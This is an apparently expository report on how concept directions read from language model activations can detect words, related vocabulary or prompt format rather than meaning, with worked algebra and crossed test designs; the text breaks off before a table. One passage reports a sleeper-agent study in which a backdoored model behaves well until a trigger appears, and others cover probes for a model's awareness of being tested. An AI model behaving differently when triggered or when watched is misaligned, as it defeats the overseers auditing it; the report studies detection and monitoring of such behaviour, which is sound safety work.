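# Telling word identity from meaning in concept directions read from language models

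## Concept directions, and what they can detect instead of meaning

A concept direction is a vector that researchers use to detect a concept in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes from text. They look for a direction that goes with a concept such as deception or fear, then score new text by how far its activations lie along that direction. Safety auditors are interested in the method because it takes little compute, needs no retraining, and may pick up something that the model's output leaves out. But a high score can also come from particular words rather than the concept, and the score alone doesn't show which. A direction meant for violence may respond to the word "kill", and a direction meant for grief may respond to mentions of funerals and lilies.

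### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding, which depends only on which token it is. A stack of layers (32 of them in the model Llama-3-8B) then changes that vector step by step. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it, leaving out some rescaling, as

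$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The embedding stays in the sum all the way up, which is one reason why word identity is so easy to pick up by accident.

A text of fifty tokens has fifty activations at every layer, so someone has to choose which to read. The usual choices are the last token, where attention can have gathered information from everything before it, and the average over all tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried both for four concepts, including ambition and envy. Reading the last token at the embedding layer gave close to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, as expected, because the vector there represents only the final token. The average of a text's embeddings, however, contains a trace of every word even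 before the first layer has processed the text.

### Building a direction and reading it

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Collect activations $H^+$ from texts with the concept and $H^-$ from texts without it, and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is its dot product with this direction, $h \cdot w$. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, first scales $w$ to length 1. This report calls the score at a stated layer and token position a readout.

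Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for texts with the concept and (1, 1) for texts without it. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 and one at (0.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second number does not affect the score because its average was the same in both sets. Any average difference between the sets does affect the score, whether or not it has to do with the concept.

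Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a trigger appears in its prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of short exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They used the difference in mean activation at the final token between the two versions as the direction, then projected other prompts onto it. The resulting scores distinguished triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%.

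AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It needs no threshold, but it depends heavily on which negative examples are used. If the word "kill" appears in every violent text of a test set and in none of the peaceful ones, a detector for "kill" gets a perfect AUROC for violence.

The main alternative to the difference in means is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict the label from the activations. Its weights also form a direction, often a different one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the difference in means as a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the probe as a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*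 (2026) explains that the best probe tilts away from the line between the two averages to account for variation within each class. It may therefore rely on variation that merely correlates with the concept. An auditor cannot avoid the problem by switching methods, because both learn from whatever separates the two sets of text.

### Four things a high score may reflect

The crudest thing a concept direction can detect instead of meaning is token identity, or which vocabulary item stands at a position, whatever it means there. "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, while "How can I kill a person?" is about violence. If a readout for violent intent scores both prompts high, and drops when "stop" replaces "kill", it is detecting the token. The first prompt comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), and *aiXamine* (2025), a later safety evaluation,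 quotes it as an example of a homonym. *XSTest* contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe contrasts that differ from them by small edits. It tested refusals rather than readouts, but found the same failure. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, which the paper attributes to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

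Common recipes for building concept directions can produce one that detects a word instead of its meaning. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an automated agent instructions for building a direction from 25 sentence pairs, each pair identical "except for the concept-bearing token". Matching the rest of the sentence is good practice, but it also means that the token and the concept always change together, so the pairs can't show which of the two the direction detects.

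Associated vocabulary is harder to spot, because no single word reveals it. Take "She folded his shirts into a box and could not close the lid" and "The florist delivered lilies for the casket and drove back for lunch." The first is about grief and the second is about work, yet the second has more words associated with mourning. Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that stories about grief share words even when "grief" never appears. Barenholtz tested this with static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, so "sharp" has one vector in both "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Averaging these vectors over each story discards word order, but the averages still distinguished twelve emotions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion.

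A third possibility is that the direction detects prompt format. "What is the capital of Peru? (A) Lima (B) Quito. Answer with one letter" and "hey, what's the capital of Peru again?" are the same question in different formats. If a researcher builds a direction for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chats, the direction may only detect multiple-choice layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates evaluation from format by using evaluation and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual form. The most useful of these four groups contains real user queries that a model has rewritten as strict benchmark items.

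A concept direction may also track meaning. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged activations over stories about each emotion, from the 50th token on, and subtracted the average across emotions. To check that the directions tracked more than surface features, they used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and read the activations just before the model's reply. The sentence describes an ordinary dose when X is 500 and an emergency when X is 10,000. According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" score rose with the dose and the "calm" score fell. This is good evidence that the directions track meaning, but if this template stands alone, a direction that responded to large numbers would produce the same result. A companion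 template in which a larger number is good news, such as months of savings left, would distinguish the two explanations.

A single score can contain all four. Projection is a sum, so small contributions from the word "kill", from crime vocabulary and from real violent intent add up. An auditor therefore has to ask how much each contributes.

### A working definition of semantic content

An auditor can test how well a readout tracks meaning without settling what "meaning" is. A readout tracks semantic content to the extent that it stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, as in paraphrase and translation, and changes when the meaning changes but the words stay nearly the same. Both conditions are necessary because a readout that returned the same number for every text would meet the first.

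*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the idea into a form one can count. Its test items are triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares words with the anchor. The model succeeds on a triplet when the anchor and the paraphrase lie closer together than either lies to the distractor. That test compares whole activation vectors, but it carries over to a single score $s$:

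$$|s(a) - s(p)| < \min\big(|s(a) - s(d)|,\ |s(p) - s(d)|\big)$$

For a threat readout, $a$ might be "He threatened the clerk", $p$ might be "He told the cashier she would get hurt", and $d$ might be "He thanked the clerk". The distractor $d$ has to differ from $a$ in the concept under test, because otherwise there is no reason to expect the inequality to hold.

The table gives what each kind of detector should do under four changes to a text.

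| The readout detects | Paraphrase | Translation | Small edit that changes the meaning | New layout, same content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token | drops if the token goes | usually drops | stays if the token survives | stays |
| Associated vocabulary | often stays | uncertain | mostly stays | stays |
| Format | stays | stays | stays | moves |
| Meaning | stays | stays | moves | stays |

Paraphrasing is a weaker check for meaning than it seems. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) had a language model reword 500 text pairs for each of several personality traits, changing the wording and syntax but keeping the meaning. The internal features selected for each trait still passed their thresholds, which the paper takes as confirmation of their semantic depth. But the tokens that most often activated its extraversion feature include "energy", "enthusiasm", "lively" and a fair number of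 commas. A reworded sentence about a lively person probably still contains similar vocabulary. The check is evidence that the features don't depend on a single token, but it doesn't rule out that they respond to vocabulary associated with the trait.

Translation removes more of the surface cues. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) uses 1,200 sentences in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, built around 40 properties such as "hot". It includes both exact matches across languages and nearby concepts from the same domain. The nearby concepts are needed because a readout for "hot" that also scored high on everything else about temperature would still do very well on translated sentences.

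Negation makes the definition harder to apply. In "She was not afraid of the dog", the word "afraid" is present and the subject is fear, but nobody is frightened. Whether a fear readout should score this sentence high depends on whether the auditor meant "text about fear" or "a character who feels fear", which has to be decided before scoring. Even then, a high score does not prove that the readout is lexical. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reviews classical accounts of human comprehension, in which people first represent the non-negated content and then revise it, and finds that language models suppress the original answer and promote alternatives. A readout taken before that correction is complete might detect fear content that is really there. Mentioning a word can also prime a model to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions such as "do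 not say Paris" and found that the instruction had raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27.2% of failures, against 12.8% of successes.

Researchers disagree about how well truth directions work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail to generalise to negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this and suggests that the outcome depends more on the model than on the probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, a threshold far below what an auditor would need.

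The context that settles a word's sense may come after the word. In "The bank was muddy", a model that processes text from left to right reaches "bank" before "muddy", so a reading at "bank" is little evidence of meaning, and the auditor should take the reading at a later token. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested 12-layer models and found that fewer than 1% of neurons at any layer strongly distinguished word senses. A direction combines many neurons, so it may still separate senses that no single neuron does.

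### Detecting a concept and representing it

An auditor wants a readout that is high when the model is, for instance, deceiving someone and low when it is not, even on kinds of text missing from the test set. A good AUROC is evidence only that the detector works on texts like those in the test. Sometimes that is enough, and Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector on the grounds that a safety filter only has to flag the danger. But MacDiarmid and colleagues explained their own result by saying that triggered and ordinary activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the 99% score is little evidence that the particular direction they used represents danger.

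Saying that a model represents a concept is a stronger claim than saying that the concept can be decoded from its internal states. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Decoding provides evidence only for the first condition, which is easy to meet. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but does not represent the ink. For beliefs in particular, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity across domains, and argues that neither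 accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. A direction that detects vocabulary is most likely to fail the uniformity standard, because vocabulary changes with the subject.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Yetman rejects this requirement, arguing that a mostly inaccurate map can still guide a driver who keeps to the highways. The requirement is still worth keeping for an audit. When a violence readout gives "How can I kill a Python process?" a high score, it has either wrongly detected violence or correctly detected the word "kill", and the score alone doesn't show which.

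## How a difference of means picks up word identity

A violence readout can be wrong about the Python prompt even if the model distinguishes violence from computing perfectly well, because averaging alone is enough to cause the error. If "kill" is more common in the violent texts than in the peaceful ones, subtracting the peaceful average from the violent one leaves a component for the word itself in the direction. A little algebra gives the size of that component.

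### The word term

Suppose that an activation is the sum of a vector for the concept, a vector for each word in the text, and noise:

$$h = c\,v + \sum_j x_j u_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $v$ is what the concept adds. Likewise $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the text, and $u_j$ is what that word adds. The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same average in both classes. Let $p_j^+$ be the share of texts with the concept that contain word $j$, and $p_j^-$ the share of texts without the concept that contain it. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

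$$w = v + \sum_j \left(p_j^+ - p_j^-\right) u_j$$

So the direction is $v$ plus the sum of every word's vector, each weighted by the word's frequency in texts with the concept minus its frequency in texts without it. A word that is equally common in both classes has zero weight. A word that is more common in the texts without the concept has a negative weight and lowers the score of any text that contains it.

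More data does not remove vocabulary from the direction. With $n$ texts per class, the random error in $w$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the gaps in word frequency come from how somebody wrote or chose the texts, so they settle at their true values instead of at zero. A direction can therefore be very stable and still contain a lot of vocabulary. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used stories written by language models to build directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions from separate sets of 8 stories per side had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, while directions from two halves of the full 1,000 stories reached 0.994 to 0.995. This is good evidence that the sampling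 error has almost gone, but both halves contain the same word gaps, so they would agree just as well if the direction were mostly vocabulary.

The gaps in that data are easy to find, even though the generator wrote both stories in a pair from the same setup, with the same characters, genre and language. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one, a gap of 0.195. For "admit" the counts are 76 and 18, a gap of 0.29.

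The additive model is exact at the embedding layer but a simplification after it, because attention and the MLPs change a word's contribution according to its context. If the researcher averages over tokens, the difference in means at the embedding layer is the sum of each token's embedding times the difference in its share of tokens between the two sets of text. The embedding stays in the residual stream, so this word term reaches later layers, which can strengthen or cancel it. There is also evidence of a word-specific part in later layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* took the mean activation for each of 62 words and subtracted the mean for its synonyms, which should leave the word's form without its meaning. The remainders were concentrated in a few dozen dimensions, as one would expect if words add fairly consistent vectors of their own.

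### A worked example

Let the concept be danger, with $v = (1, 0)$, and let the word "warning" have the vector $(0, 2)$. The word occurs in 80% of the dangerous texts and 10% of the harmless ones. The difference in means is

$$w = (1, 0) + 0.7 \times (0, 2) = (1,\ 1.4)$$

Leaving out noise, there are four kinds of text:

| Text | Share of its class | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with "warning" | 80% | (1, 2) | 3.8 |
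| Dangerous, without it | 20% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless, with "warning" | 10% | (0, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmless, without it | 90% | (0, 0) | 0 |

The 80% of dangerous texts that contain "warning" outscore every harmless text, and the other 20% outscore only the 90% of harmless texts that also lack the word. The AUROC is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which looks close to perfect. But the direction ranks harmless texts with the word above dangerous texts without it. For example, "The warning light on the coffee machine means it needs water" scores 2.8, while "She cut the brake lines on her neighbour's car" scores 1. These pairs barely lower the AUROC because they make up only 2% of the comparisons. On a test set where every harmless text contains "warning" and no dangerous text does, every comparison is of this kind, and the AUROC of the same direction is 0.

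The word contributes so much to the score partly because the length of its vector counts twice, first in the direction and again when the readout scores a text containing the word. With a frequency gap of 0.7 and a vector of length 2, the word adds 0.7 × 2² = 2.8 to a score, while the concept, with a vector of length 1, adds 1² = 1. At these lengths, the word adds more than the concept whenever its frequency gap is above 0.25.

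Smaller gaps in word frequency can add up to the same effect, which is how associated vocabulary gets into a direction. Suppose twenty words each have a perpendicular vector of length 2 and a gap of 0.05. Each word adds 0.2 to the score of a text that contains it, so a harmless text with six of them scores 1.2, higher than a dangerous text with none. No single word would look suspicious in a list of frequencies.

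Noise makes the problem harder to notice. If each coordinate has noise with variance 0.25, the AUROC of $(1, 1.4)$ on the original data is 0.93, while the correct direction $(1, 0)$ gets 0.92. Someone choosing between them by AUROC on this data would pick the direction that includes word identity. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. The second coordinate would stay around 1.4, while its standard error would fall from about 0.12 at 100 texts per class to about 0.01 at 10,000.

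Equal word frequencies keep the word out of the direction, which is why test and training sets are balanced. If "warning" is as common in harmless texts as in dangerous ones, the gap is zero, the direction is $(1, 0)$, and the coffee machine scores 0. But the vector for "warning" may well point partly the same way as the concept of danger. If it is $(1, 2)$ instead of $(0, 2)$, balanced frequencies still recover $v$, but the coffee machine scores 1, the same as the cut brake lines.

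### How large the word term is in real directions

The example is deliberately severe, with a cosine of only 0.58 between $(1, 1.4)$ and the true direction. Nobody knows $v$ for real directions, but Scherbakov and colleagues ran a test that comes fairly close for ten of their concept pairs in the model Qwen3-8B. They replaced every occurrence of the 30 words most typical of each side with a neutral noun such as "place" or "thing", then built the directions again. The cosine between the new and old directions was 0.94 to 0.98 for eight of the ten pairs, 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". When they replaced 60 other words instead, every cosine was 0.98 or higher.

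That is good evidence against dependence on a handful of words, at least for most of the ten, but much weaker evidence against dependence on vocabulary in general, because the masking removed only 60 words and the stories differ in many more. A scorer that used only word and word-pair counts distinguished the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986 across all the concept pairs. The masking can also overstate dependence on words, since replacing "sorry" with "thing" removes some of the apology as well as the word.

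The stories are in five languages, which provides a separate check. "Sorry" has a gap of 0.195 in the English stories, but if it appears only there, its gap over all 1,000 stories per side is 0.039. A direction that consisted mainly of individual tokens would also be quite different in each language. In the models' middle layers, the difference between the Mandarin contrast and the average of the other four languages' contrasts was only 9–12% as long as the overall direction, so most of the direction doesn't depend on particular tokens. It could still depend on associated vocabulary, because a Mandarin story about admitting an error will contain Mandarin words for apologies.

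Besides words, anything else that differs on average between the classes also adds a term to the sum, including other concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the difference in means as a broad, entangled mixture of concepts and splits it into narrower directions. The texts that match each narrower direction have more in common with one another.

### What a trained classifier does with the same texts

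Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a classical way to train a linear classifier. It starts from the same difference in means, but gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = S^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two class averages and $S$ is the covariance within the classes, averaged over the two.

In the example with noise, the first coordinate has a within-class variance of 0.25. The second has the same noise plus the variation from the word itself, because some dangerous texts lack "warning" and some harmless ones contain it. That adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.64 among the dangerous texts and 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36 among the harmless ones, or 0.5 on average. The total is 0.75, and LDA gives

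$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \left(\frac{1}{0.25},\ \frac{1.4}{0.75}\right) \approx (4,\ 1.87)$$

The harmless text with the word now scores 3.73 on average, and the dangerous text without it scores 4. This order is right, but the gap is small. With noise in the individual texts, the dangerous one scores higher about 53% of the time, compared with about 7% for the difference in means. The order also depends on the amount of noise. If the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the harmless text averages 3.5 and the dangerous one 3.33, which is the wrong order.

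LDA does better because the word is an unreliable sign of danger in this data. It still gives the word positive weight, because the word helps to predict the label. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a similar example in which French text is disproportionately about men, and a probe for French could learn to use that correlation.

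### Patterns and filters

The difference in means is a pattern, which describes how activations move when the concept changes, while LDA is a filter for reading the concept from activations as well as possible. Haufe and colleagues made this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers were interpreting classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

Suppose one coordinate contains the concept plus some interference, and another contains only the interference. The best filter subtracts the second from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, so half of its weight falls on a coordinate unrelated to the concept. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because only the first coordinate changes with the concept. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the measurements gives the pattern. For two classes, the pattern is proportional to the difference in means, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) derives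 for concept vectors.

In language models, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from its pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which activations would produce the correct answer. Across 150 probes, the pattern and the difference in means were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights were also less stable when each probe was trained five times on overlapping data. The two least similar versions of each probe had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

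*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* argues that the pattern specifies a concept better than the filter does, for example when training a model not to rely on that concept. When the concept changes by $\delta$, the activation moves by $\delta v$, where $v$ is the pattern, and a linear output with weights $r$ changes by $\delta\,(r \cdot v)$. The output ignores the concept only if $r \cdot v$ is zero. Making $r$ perpendicular to the filter does not ensure this, because $r \cdot v$ can still take any value. Similarly, projecting out the filter to delete a concept blocks one detector, but another linear detector can usually still recover the concept from what remains.

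The paper tested this on an image model that classified birds as landbirds or waterbirds, with a penalty for relying on the background. It tried a family of directions running from the filter, through the difference in means, to the axis along which activations vary most, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. Penalising the filter gave 61–63%. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved away from the filter and levelled off around the difference in means, although one of the two classifiers gained another 1.5 points a little beyond it. The experiment therefore supports patterns over filters for this purpose, but doesn't show that the difference in means is exactly the best choice.

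The derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to compute the direction. The bird experiment met this assumption by showing the same birds on both backgrounds. The danger data doesn't meet it, because the word "warning" is correlated with danger. Converting the LDA weights $(4, 1.87)$ into a pattern gives $(1, 1.4)$ again, which returns the word's component to its full size. The argument helps an auditor choose a method once the texts are balanced, but it doesn't justify leaving them unbalanced.

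Even on balanced texts, a filter can be better than the pattern for flagging danger, although the pattern better describes where danger is. If "warning" has the vector $(1, 2)$, as in the earlier case, and occurs in half of each class, the difference in means gives the coffee machine and the brake lines the same score of 1. LDA gives the filter $(3.33, -1.33)$, which scores the brake lines 3.33 and the coffee machine 0.67. Its negative weight on the second coordinate cancels most of what the word adds to the score through the first.

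### False-positive concept vectors

A classifier can learn to detect a concept fairly well without seeing any examples of it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this in ResNet50, an image recognition model. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish 50 images that the first had wrongly labelled "horse" from other images without horses. Tested on real examples of the concepts, the second classifiers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing.

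The mean cosine between the two vectors was 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that often share a room, had a cosine of 0.44. The paper concludes that ordinary concept vectors owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations. But the procedure itself produces some of the similarity between the two vectors. A false positive is by definition an image that scores high along the first vector, so a second vector that singles out false positives will resemble the first, even if the first is a good but noisy detector of horses. The paper's pictures of what the vectors respond to are more direct evidence. Images optimised to match the "car" vector showed vegetation and pieces of road. Difference-in-means vectors had the same problem, as their pictures were typically indistinguishable from those of the trained classifiers.

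The danger example shows how the same thing would happen with words. With a threshold halfway between the class averages, the false positives of $(1, 1.4)$ are exactly the harmless texts that contain "warning". Subtracting the average of the other harmless texts from the average of these gives $(0, 2)$, which is the word vector. It has a cosine of 0.81 with $(1, 1.4)$ and, counting ties as half, an AUROC of 0.85 on the original data, although no dangerous text was used to compute it. An auditor who suspects that a direction is picking up a word could therefore start by reading its false positives.

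### When the word and the label always coincide

LDA had an advantage only because "warning" was missing from some dangerous texts and present in some harmless ones. Suppose now that every dangerous text contains it and no harmless text does. Then $x = c$, and the model becomes

$$h = c\,(v + u) + \varepsilon$$

The data contain only the sum $v + u$, which here is $(1, 2)$. The activations would be the same if the concept's vector were $(0, 2)$ and the word's $(1, 0)$, or if the model had no representation of danger and the word's vector were $(1, 2)$. Any method, linear or nonlinear, that uses only these activations and labels returns the same direction in all three cases, so it can't be right in all of them.

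The difference in means is $(1, 2)$. The word no longer varies within either class, so both within-class variances are 0.25 and LDA gives $(4, 8)$, which points in the same direction. The AUROC without noise is 1. On new texts, $(1, 2)$ would give the coffee machine text a score of 4 and the brake lines text a score of 1.

When two features always occur together in a data set, separating them requires information from outside it, though not necessarily much. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* describes an experiment with a training set of 2,066 birds whose type and background always went together. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of type and background. A second method estimated the background direction from 128 extra images, showing 64 birds on both backgrounds, and penalised the model for relying on it. When the whole model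 was trainable, this raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%. For text, the equivalent would be a small set of examples, some where "warning" appears without danger and others where danger appears without the word.

### Reading position, averaging and single-word vectors

So far, the model has counted a word as present if it occurs anywhere in the text. But how much of the word's vector appears in the readout depends on where the researcher takes it.

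When the difference of means is taken at a single position, the word at that position has the most direct influence. If every text ends with the same token, such as a full stop, that token has no frequency gap and its identity cancels. Earlier words then contribute only what attention has carried forward. If all the texts with the concept end in "yes" and all the others end in "no", the gap is as large as it can be, and the direction contains the whole difference between the two word vectors. The pairs used to build the sleeper-agent detector are close to this case.

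Reading too early causes a different problem when a concept's name takes several tokens. "New York" and "New Zealand", for example, might both begin with the token "New". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared pairs of concepts that share a first token, with 37 pairs in each of its two larger models. A direction based on the first token must score both concepts in a pair equally, because they share that token. A method that also used information from later tokens could tell them apart.

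Averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of individual words. If "warning" affects only its own position in a text of 50 tokens, it adds $(0, 0.04)$ to the average instead of $(0, 2)$. If danger is present at every token, its contribution stays at $(1, 0)$. The direction becomes $(1, 0.028)$, which points almost entirely along danger. One reason Mehrafarin and Konstas give for averaging is that the content of individual tokens partly cancels, while whatever the activations have in common remains.

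In practice the dilution is smaller, because attention copies information about a word into later positions, so it enters the average more than once. Averaging also does little to reduce the effect of associated vocabulary, because a text about danger contains many words typical of the subject and their contributions add up. Barenholtz's results with averaged static embeddings are an example. Averaging over tokens therefore reduces the influence of one conspicuous word more than that of a subject's general vocabulary.

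Vectors built from a single concept word have the largest word term. For example, the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king", used as a direction for gender, contains gender but also anything else that separates those two words. Putting the words in more sentences doesn't remove these other differences. Park and colleagues define concept directions through such pairs and require a direction to be common to all of them, so "woman" minus "man" must be parallel to "queen" minus "king".

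Using many different word pairs comes closer to that ideal. With $N$ pairs, each word has a gap of only $1/N$. The part that all the pairs share stays the same size, while the combined length of the parts specific to each pair shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, provided those parts are unrelated. Suppose that in the 25-pair recipe from *Retrieval is Enough*, each pair's specific part has length 2. If all 25 pairs use the same word and the same replacement, that part keeps its full length in the direction. With 25 different pairs, the combined length falls to 0.4. The word term therefore shrinks with more words for the same concept, but not with more texts containing the same word. Adding words doesn't remove anything else that all those words have in common.

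Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, built directions this way for 27 concepts, using between 4 and 228 word pairs for each and giving the model one word at a time. They compared these directions with differences between the model's output vocabulary vectors, the fixed vectors it uses to choose the next token. The vocabulary differences lay mostly along axes where the vocabulary vectors vary a lot, while the directions from activations lay mostly along axes where those vectors vary little. So even for an isolated word, the model's activations are not just a copy of a fixed word vector. The directions can still reflect word identity, because the word was the model's only input.

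*AutoLexSteer* (2026) added two kinds of vector to a running model. A plain difference of input embeddings made the model produce the target word, but the surrounding text was confused or mixed with material from the original word. A vector from the paper's own method, which uses activations, produced coherent text, but when trained on a single word it remained highly focused on that word.

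## Building test sets in which words and meaning vary separately

Keeping word identity out of a concept direction requires texts in which the concept and its usual words vary independently. Such a crossed set includes texts that express the concept without its usual words and texts that use those words without expressing the concept, so it can be used to build a better direction or to test an existing one.

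### Crossing the words with the concept

The auditor starts by listing the words and formats that correlate with the label in the existing data. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined a set of 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness have used. A classifier given only word counts separated the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Its most useful words included "choice", "choices" and "say" for testing, and "write", "message" and "me" for deployment. The words differ because the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. For this set, the auditor's list would begin with multiple-choice layout and requests to write something.

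The next step is to cross each item on the list with the concept. For danger and the word "warning", that gives four cells:

| | Contains "warning" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | He ignored the warning and drank the solvent. | She cut the brake lines on her neighbour's car. |
| Harmless | The warning light on the coffee machine means it needs water. | The train was ten minutes late. |

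The solvent and train examples don't distinguish a danger detector from a detector for the word "warning", because both detectors would rank them correctly. The brake-line and coffee-machine examples belong to the conflict cells, where the two detectors disagree.

With the same number of texts in each cell, the auditor can measure how much the concept and the word each add to a score. Let $m_{cx}$ be the average score in a cell, where $c$ is 1 for dangerous texts and $x$ is 1 for texts with the word. Then

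$$\text{concept effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{11} - m_{01}) + (m_{10} - m_{00})\right]$$

$$\text{word effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{11} - m_{10}) + (m_{01} - m_{00})\right]$$

The formulas recover the concept effect of 1 and the word effect of 2.8 for the direction $(1, 1.4)$ from its four scores in the earlier example. If scores within a cell have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each cell has $n$ texts, both estimates have a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sigma/10$ for 100 texts per cell.

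The cells also have to match in length and topic, because any other difference between them is a further cue. In a set of harmful and harmless instructions that Noël used as a second case, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.80. If all the harmless texts with "warning" are about kitchen appliances, a direction could pass the test by detecting that topic. Writing all four versions of each scene with the same people and place removes most of these differences.

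Finally, the auditor holds back the conflict cells for testing. For example, *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict, on three labels, which capabilities a user's query calls for. On ordinary test queries, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had a joint accuracy of 94%, compared with 83% for a word-count classifier. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, these accuracies fell to 60% and 39%. The probe's lead doubled from 11 points to 22, which is evidence that it used more than words. But the probe's own accuracy fell by 34 points, so it probably relied on many of the same cues, although the misleading queries may have been harder.

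Conflict texts in the training data can also help improve a direction. The test then needs conflict texts with different cues and from different sources, because a probe can learn the peculiarities of those it trained on.

### Evaluation awareness with format crossed

Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed evaluation with format by using four groups of prompts:

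- benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic
- user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations
- ShareGPT requests that the model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in benchmark format, leaving out requests that fitted none of the three benchmarks
- opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues, as casual evaluation prompts

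The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the raw user requests. Devbunova therefore sampled requests until the length distributions matched, with 1,076 prompts in each group. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained on the usual contrast, benchmark questions versus user requests, and the other on all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

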